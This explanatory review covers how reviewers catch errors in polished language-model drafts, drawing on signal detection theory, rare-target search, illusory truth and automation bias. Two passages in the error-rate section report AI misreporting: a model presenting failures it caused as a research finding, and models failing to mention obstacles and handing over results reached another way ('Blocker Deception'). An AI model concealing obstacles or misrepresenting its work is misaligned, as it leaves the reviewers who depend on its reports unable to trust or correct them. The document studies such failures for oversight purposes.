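# How professionals detect errors in fluent, authoritative-looking outputs from language models

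## What reviewers look for and how their success is measured

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Doctors, lawyers, programmers, researchers and teachers now use language models for first drafts, but the person who signs the letter or files the brief is still responsible for its contents, so someone has to check the draft for errors. Researchers study how well professionals do this by giving them machine-written drafts with known mistakes. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for some eighty years, measuring how people watch screens and inspect images for things that rarely appear.

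A family doctor might review a reply drafted by the practice's software to a 78-year-old patient who has asked whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft is kind and well organised, and it gives the usual dose correctly. But it doesn't mention that she also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, or that taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Even if every sentence in the draft is true, following it could put her in hospital.

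A consequential error is a mistake that would change a decision or harm someone if it were acted on. A clumsy greeting is also a fault, but it doesn't matter much here. Reviewers have limited time, and the number of faults they correct is a poor measure of how many consequential errors they found.

### Kinds of error

The same reply could contain other kinds of errors, and reviewers need to check for each kind differently. It might mention a kidney test from March that nobody ran. This is a hallucination, which is content that a language model invents and presents as fact. The example lawyers know best is a court case that doesn't exist. A reviewer can usually catch a hallucination by searching for what the reply mentions and finding no record of it.

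A misdescribed real source is harder to catch than an invented one. Suppose an orthopaedic surgeon wrote to the practice last year advising against anti-inflammatory tablets, and the draft cites the letter in support of them. The letter has the right date, so a reviewer who checks only that it is on file will be reassured. A reviewer would have to read the relevant paragraph to see the problem.

In faulty reasoning, the facts are correct but the conclusion does not follow from them, as in "the patient's kidneys work normally, therefore ibuprofen is safe for her." Overgeneralisation applies a finding beyond the people or conditions studied, as when a trial in young athletes with sprained knees is used to advise a woman of 78. An omission leaves out information the output should have included, such as the patient's warfarin. Because there are no wrong words to notice, a doctor cannot find the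 omission by rereading the output without already knowing, or looking up, what else the patient takes.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) compiles a long list of finer error categories from the technical literature, with separate entries for speculation stated as certainty and for text that departs from the document it summarises. In the study, people graded answers from several models over three rounds and often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and grounding in sources. A scheme with fifteen categories may therefore be more useful to researchers than to doctors. Coarse distinctions still matter for measurement, because a reviewer can be very good at spotting invented references but very bad at spotting omissions.

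### How often current models err

The number of errors a reviewer should expect depends heavily on the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand against the rubric they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

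The verdict is the same for newer models. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

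In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its write-up presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the low budget had caused them. A reviewer who checked only that the runs had failed would have missed the error. The error was in the inference, so finding it requires asking why the runs failed.

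Other tests of long tasks, run on somewhat older models, had similar results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 office tasks that industry experts built around nearly 2,000 source files, including contradictory emails and chat messages. The best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, satisfied every criterion on 3% of the tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an AI system's work on freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

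We can't infer the error rate for the doctor's inbox from these scores, because a week-long project is graded on many items and fails if any one of them fails. If a report contains 100 claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. At the same error rate, a three-sentence reply with one claim per sentence would be entirely correct about 97% of the time. A reviewer of long work can therefore assume that it contains an error and has to find it. Most short routine drafts are fine, so the reviewer has to stay alert for the few that are not. Work that usually contained errors can also become mostly reliable as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

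The mix of errors is shifting as well. Artificial Analysis sorted failures by the strength of the model. Weaker models most often missed relevant files or produced unusable work, which is easy to notice. Stronger models more often made errors that were mostly omissions, leaving some requirement of the task unmet, including requirements buried in the source files. Even the strong models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files, so errors are also more common where a reviewer has the most to read. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, has a similar impression of the newest system. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and are therefore harder to describe.

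A model may also fail to mention an obstacle it met during the work, such as a missing file, and hand over a result it reached some other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Reviewers can't detect the remaining ones from the finished document alone and need the record of how the model did the work, if anyone kept it.

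### Hits, false alarms and planted errors

Two proportions describe a reviewer's success. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as errors. Neither rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who flags every item has a perfect hit rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

Calculating either requires knowing which drafts are wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. A log of corrections records the errors that reviewers caught but not those they missed. Asking the reviewers is not much more reliable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. About 68% had noticed hallucinations, and more than half of these recognised them by the poor quality of the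 content. Another 14% did not know whether they had encountered any, and one of them said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

Experimenters and managers therefore plant errors, deliberately putting mistakes into an output to measure how often reviewers find them. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and the reviewer catches six. The hit rate is 30%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The planted errors must also resemble natural ones. If a reviewer catches every misplaced decimal point but no omissions, the average hit rate doesn't show how well they catch either type.

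The hit rate then gives the number that patients and clients care about. With N drafts, a share p of which contain an error, and a hit rate h:

Errors released = N × p × (1 − h)

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 drafted replies, and the doctor reviewing them has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. For simplicity, assume each wrong draft contains one error.

| | 5% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
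|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 3 |
| Errors released | 35 | 7 |
| Sound drafts flagged | about 48 | about 50 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 18 |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns. The better model makes 28 fewer errors, but the doctor's flags also become a poor guide to which drafts contain errors, because there are many more sound drafts to flag by mistake. A doctor who has just opened seventeen charts without finding an error may well check the next one less carefully, or not open it at all.

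The hit rate h in the formula has to include errors in drafts that nobody checks. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on a model's output without verifying its accuracy. A reviewer who properly examines half the drafts and catches 60% of the errors in that half has an overall hit rate of 30%. A reviewer who reads every draft but catches only 30% of the errors has the same hit rate, but the remedy is quite different.

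### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

A reviewer can also raise the hit rate by becoming more suspicious, without reading any better. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and entered psychology in the 1950s, measures skill and suspicion separately. Applied to review, it assumes that each draft causes the reviewer some degree of unease. Wrong drafts cause more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap because some sound drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every draft that causes unease above a threshold. The distance between the two averages measures the reviewer's skill, called sensitivity, and the position of the threshold, called the criterion, reflects the reviewer's willingness to flag.

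If unease follows a bell curve of the same width for both sorts of draft, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f are enough to work out both quantities:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The doctor in the example has a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 1.08. A d′ of zero would mean the doctor could not tell wrong drafts from sound ones, and a positive c means reluctance to flag. Suppose the practice manager tells the doctor to be more careful, and the only effect is to lower the doctor's threshold for flagging. To catch 60% of the errors with the same sensitivity, the doctor must accept a false alarm rate of about 19%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, 20 errors escape instead of 35, and about 183 sound replies get an unnecessary second look. That may be worthwhile,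 but the doctor is no better at telling wrong drafts from sound ones. Raising d′ usually takes more information.

Where should the line go? The theory has an answer for a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down. Flag the draft when

(chance of this evidence if the draft is wrong) ÷ (chance of this evidence if it is sound) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The term with p is 19 when 5% of drafts are wrong and 99 when 1% are, so flagging a draft takes stronger evidence when errors are rarer. The doctor in the example flags a draft once the evidence is about 3.4 times likelier to come from a wrong draft than from a sound one. At a 5% error rate, that threshold suits someone who thinks a miss is five to six times as bad as a needless check, which is far too low a ratio when a patient is bleeding. If the error rate were 1%, with the same ratio and sensitivity, the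 formula would give a threshold so high that the doctor would catch about 2% of the errors.

A reviewer's hit rate can therefore fall when errors become rare even if the reviewer is not lazy. The reviewer may be responding sensibly to the odds but misjudging how serious a miss is. In experiments, people usually shift their threshold for flagging an error in the direction the formula prescribes, but not as far.

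### Rare errors

The best-known demonstration comes from visual search, the study of how people find a target among other things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The tools were no harder to see when they were rarer, but volunteers missed more of them: 7% when half the displays contained a tool, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

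In later experiments with simulated luggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a change in criterion, meaning how readily searchers report a target, and found no loss of sensitivity (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007). Several attempts to correct it with instructions or payment failed. Wolfe and Van Wert found that searchers who seldom find anything also give up sooner on each display (*Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, 2010). Reviewers who seldom find errors might similarly start to skim.

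Even experts doing their own work miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital screening service. They spread them over nine months, so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the readers in the later session knew they were in a study, but it is still the nearest thing to a direct test of this effect in professional practice. If half the drafts in an experiment on reviewing machine drafts contain an error, the hit rate will probably overstate how well reviewers do when errors are rarer.

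Some studies challenge the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. However, their measure averages over every possible threshold for calling an image abnormal, so it would not detect a change in readers' willingness to flag. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, raised a stronger objection. Most of the extra misses disappeared when searchers could take back their last answer, which suggests that people had pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit and noticed a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with harder, luggage-like images and found that the chance to correct did not remove the effect. Habit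 therefore explains some of the effect, mainly where the target is obvious once seen, and few consequential errors in a good draft are that obvious.

A better model can still let fewer errors through in total, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rates work out to 35, 16 and 3 missed tools per 1,000 displays as tools became rarer, even though searchers missed a growing share of the tools. The total can rise only where review was good to begin with. For example, if a new model cuts the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 2% and the hit rate falls from 90% to 70%, reviewers miss 6 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 5.

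As models improve, their errors become rarer and probably also harder to detect. The easy errors, such as an unusable file or an invented reference, are likely to disappear first. The remaining errors tend to be missing requirements and unsound inferences, which leave fewer clues in the text. In terms of signal detection theory, reviewers' criterion rises because errors are rare, and their sensitivity falls because the remaining errors look more like sound work. Experiments support the change in criterion. The fall in sensitivity is an inference from the failures that Artificial Analysis and Epoch report, and testing it would require the same reviewers to read drafts from weaker and stronger models.

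### Long sessions

Attention also declines within a single sitting. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came too early to be explained by exhaustion. It largely disappeared when Mackworth told the volunteers after each signal whether they had caught it. A doctor who sends a wrong reply usually gets no such feedback, or gets it weeks later.

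Such declines again occur partly because people gradually become less or more willing to respond. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that sensitivity itself falls when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each with something held in memory. Reviewing a draft only partly fits that description. The doctor holds the patient's history in mind while reading but can stop and look at the chart again, whereas Mackworth's volunteers could not go back and recheck the dial.

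There is little evidence on how long sessions affect reviewers of machine-written text. Oliveira and colleagues observed that as the tasks became denser, their graders relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. But the team changed both the tasks and the grading forms between rounds, so tiredness is only one possible explanation.

### From images to text

The effect of rarity appears in reading tasks. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *Uncommon Errors* (Orchinik and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that people who saw mostly true news headlines became more likely to believe the false ones. People reviewing drafts are probably also more likely to miss an error when errors are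 rare.

The effect may not be the same size for reviewers. A searcher in the laboratory knows what a tool looks like and spends a few seconds on each display. A reviewer often does not know what form an error will take, and an omission cannot be seen on the page. The draft also already contains an answer, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These differences should make reviewing harder than searching. But a reviewer can look up the answer, which someone examining an X-ray usually cannot do. A doctor who opens the medication list before reading the reply can check the reply against it instead of relying on a feeling of unease.

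Measuring directly what share of errors reviewers catch would require planting errors at a realistic rate, which takes a lot of reviewing. Estimating a hit rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points either way requires about 80 errors. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, reviewers would have to read 8,000 drafts to encounter that many.

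## Why polished text hides its errors

The doctor forms an impression of the ibuprofen reply before checking anything in it. The sentences are clear, the dose is exact and the tone is knowledgeable. People rely on such cues even more when the subject is unfamiliar. The cues include how easily the text reads, its length, its use of the right technical terms, its references, its confident tone and its step-by-step reasoning.

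In human work, cues such as fluency and good organisation carry some information, because most of them take care or knowledge to produce. A trainee who doesn't understand warfarin will usually struggle to write a fluent page about it. If 90% of a trainee's sound replies are well organised but only 45% of the mistaken ones are, good organisation doubles the odds that a reply is sound. A language model has learned the style of competent replies from a great deal of competent writing, and it uses that style whether or not the content is right. If 99% of its sound replies and 99% of its mistaken ones are well organised, good organisation doesn't change the odds. A doctor who gives organisation the same weight in a model's reply as in a trainee's will trust the model too much.

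### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which someone takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that this habit is reasonable, since ease and truth often go together in the real world. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a claim can feel right because the argument for it is coherent, but also because the reader has encountered it before or because the print contrasts more with the background.

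Most experiments make statements easier to process by repeating them. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true. The statements, about politics, sport and the arts, were plausible but too obscure for most students to know. Some were repeated in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others didn't change. This increase in belief is called the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with repetition.

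Repeating a statement reliably makes it seem truer, but the effect is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that people rate repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader would rate a random repeated statement as truer than a random new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

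The effect of repetition on belief was 0.47 when people had simply read the statements the first time, but it fell to about 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they had to judge whether each statement was true at first reading. A reviewer who checks each claim on first reading may therefore be less susceptible than one who skims the draft and returns to it later. A general warning that some statements were false made no reliable difference. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even among people with the relevant knowledge.

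Judging repeated trivia is very different from reviewing a drafted clinical letter. A long draft may repeat a claim in its opening, body and conclusion, and in the meta-analysis a reworded repetition made a claim seem true about as much as an exact one did. But *The Trajectory of Truth* notes that readers may discount how easily a text reads when the reason is obvious, and a doctor who knows that the software always writes smoothly might do so. Measuring the size of the effect on reviewers requires experiments with text written by models.

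### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A model assigns each possible answer a probability, which is a rough guide to whether the answer is right but doesn't normally appear in the text. In the study, 301 members of the American public each saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The team had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

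The team measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give a score of 0.50. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Assuming bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers. The internal probabilities contained information about the models' likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

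In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident, and therefore less willing to flag an answer, but no better at telling right from wrong. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and a degree of certainty.

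Wording also strongly affected trust. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by those that began "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". Such wording can help readers if it matches the model's internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two matched, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they could see was doubtful.

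### Explanations that argue for the answer

A step-by-step rationale looks more useful than mere length because it seems to expose the reasoning to inspection. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested rationales on high-school graduates who could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant judged a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answer. The others saw the answer along with the model's full working, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

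When people saw only the answer, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Adding a one-sided explanation raised those rates to 74.0% and 58.0%. When people saw arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also report a measure they call false trust:

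False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The figure depends heavily on how often the model errs. If 5% of its answers were wrong and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with the one-sided explanation would be about 4%, although readers would still accept 58% of the errors.

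The team concludes that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. People who saw the model's full working were right overall as often as those who saw the two-sided explanation, 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

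A reviewer's sense that an explanation helped is poor evidence that it did. People rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. When they found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Lay people and primary care doctors

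*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports parallel experiments with the public and with doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition system also classified the photographs and got ten right. Participants saw its answer and a confidence figure, either alone or with a heat map of the areas that mattered, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

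The system's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on whether the system was right (figures are percentage points of accuracy gained or lost):

| Shown with the verdict | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped the most when the system was right and hurt the most when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would beat the plain verdict on average whenever the system was right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that looks only at average accuracy would therefore adopt them, even though they make people worse at catching the system's errors.

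The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case the system mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but irregular moles can have it too. Lay people also trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

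In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors looked at photographs of a wider range of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The system's advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The written explanation added the least, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the plain prediction, but that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted it.

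That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Someone who is right only 11.5% of the time can't lose much accuracy, and a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another loses none. To compare people on the same task, the team also tested 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they got no case right when the system was wrong. But a student who ignored the system and couldn't identify the condition would also meet that definition. The study gives some reason to think that expertise protects people, but it doesn't show how much.

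Xu's account, which Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is plausible: a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's explanation with it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. The doctors' confidence also followed their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations than when they worked without help. This would protect professionals only on subjects they know. A family doctor reading about a rare drug interaction may be closer to a lay person's position.

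### Radiologists and the format of an explanation

Specialists should be hardest to mislead in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, answering in free text. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis.

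Radiologists given GPT-4's step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone. The brief answer added 5.0 points and the list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time with the list and 30.4% with the step-by-step rationale. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five options can look complete, so readers stop considering anything else. They conclude that showing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

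The comparison with the brief answer does not support that. When the diagnosis and whatever explanation came with it were both wrong, radiologists who saw the brief answer followed it 30.6% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the step-by-step format. A full rationale apparently didn't make them any better at rejecting bad advice than a bare diagnosis did. GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the format. It was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% with the brief answer and 65% with the first item on the list, so some groups received better advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. When the team kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though this excluded many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

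### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

All these experiments share a measurement problem. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes readers accept every answer will raise their accuracy, even though they catch no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem, called error verifiability, which is the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right.

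A rater first judges each answer without its justification. The answers then fall into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether that first judgement was correct. Next, a rater judges the answers with their justifications. The score is the average of the four groups' shares of correct verdicts:

v_bal = ¼ × (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

Suppose a reader judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

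| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted at first (TP) | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Right, doubted at first (FN) | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, rejected at first (TN) | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, accepted at first (FP) | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |

The reader now catches four of the 20 wrong answers instead of eight, although the rise in accuracy from 78% to 83% makes the justifications seem helpful. The v_bal score is 0.60, not much above the 0.50 that someone would get by guessing or accepting everything.

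Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven models on mathematics and factual questions. More accurate models did not have more verifiable justifications, and the most accurate models on each set of questions tended to score among the lowest. The lower scores came mostly from wrong answers. Part of the cause may be training on human preferences, in which developers adjust a model towards responses that people or other raters prefer. In one small model, Tulu 3.1, raters detected 71.7% of the wrong answers in the FP group on school arithmetic before this training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong justifications more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. If readers prefer text that looks competent, training on their preferences will make wrong answers look competent too.

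Most of the raters were language models, a real weakness in research about human readers. The team compared their judgments with those of 19 undergraduates on competition-style mathematics and found only moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw no justification and 80.9% when they saw one, so the justifications did not appear to help them.

Changing the style did little to help. Rewriting justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language lowered scores on school arithmetic and had mixed effects elsewhere. Adding hedges to the answers the model was least sure of produced gains typically below 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well. These results need not conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found about wording, because hedges can convey only what the model's confidence reveals about its errors. In their experiments,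 that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that the confidence measures they tried did not pick out the answers that needed a hedge.

Adding new information did help. For mathematics, the team had a model compare the justification with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrite it to mark where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. The method failed for factual questions, probably because another attempt at a fact is no easier to check than the first. For those questions, the team had a stronger model check each claim separately and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and the method for facts requires a stronger model than the one that wrote the text.

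### When explanations do help

An explanation sometimes makes errors easier to find, because it gives the reviewer more to examine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with an AI system's verdict alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. Of these, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. But they were specialists who could check each explanation against the image of the skin.

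The effort needed to check an answer probably explains much of the difference between such results and the failures. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely make people and AI together better than either alone, because they rarely let people verify the answer. A line of arithmetic is easy to verify because the reader can redo it. A source can also make checking easy, if it is real and the reader opens it. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. A citation that nobody opens only makes the text look more competent, and Oliveira and colleagues saw plausible-looking citations hide distorted meaning from their graders.

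Vague explanations are the hardest to check because they contain little that could be false. According to Zewe, the lay people in the skin study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The reply about ibuprofen could include a paragraph on how the drug reduces inflammation and why the dose is standard, which would be true but wouldn't help the doctor. If it included the false claim that the patient takes no blood thinners, the doctor could discover the error in seconds by checking the patient's medication list.

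## How a machine's draft pulls the reviewer's judgement

The draft affects whether the doctor thinks to open the medication list, which shows that the patient takes warfarin. The doctor only has to decide whether anything is wrong with a reply that already looks sensible, whereas without a draft the doctor would read the patient's question and consider what could make ibuprofen dangerous for her. Psychologists were studying this effect in the 1990s among pilots whose cockpit computers had begun to give them diagnoses and instructions.

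### Cockpits and control rooms

Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in such a simulator, defined automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of a careful search for information.

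A person can miss a problem because a machine didn't report it, or follow the machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Skitka measured both errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

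The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

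The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore doubt a machine in general and still follow it in a particular case.

A study of process control, the running of plants and other continuous systems, found similar results. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. People generally looked up too few to confirm it, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

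In these simulators, the gauges stayed in view beside the aid's message. A drafted reply usually fills the screen, and any evidence against it is in a chart that the doctor has to open. That should make a wrong draft harder to reject than a false alarm in a cockpit, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Why people follow the machine

Part of the pull may be anchoring, which also occurs without machines. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though the number was obviously irrelevant. People also tend to search for evidence that fits an anchor, so a draft that attributes a patient's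 nausea to a tablet directs the doctor's attention to tablets.

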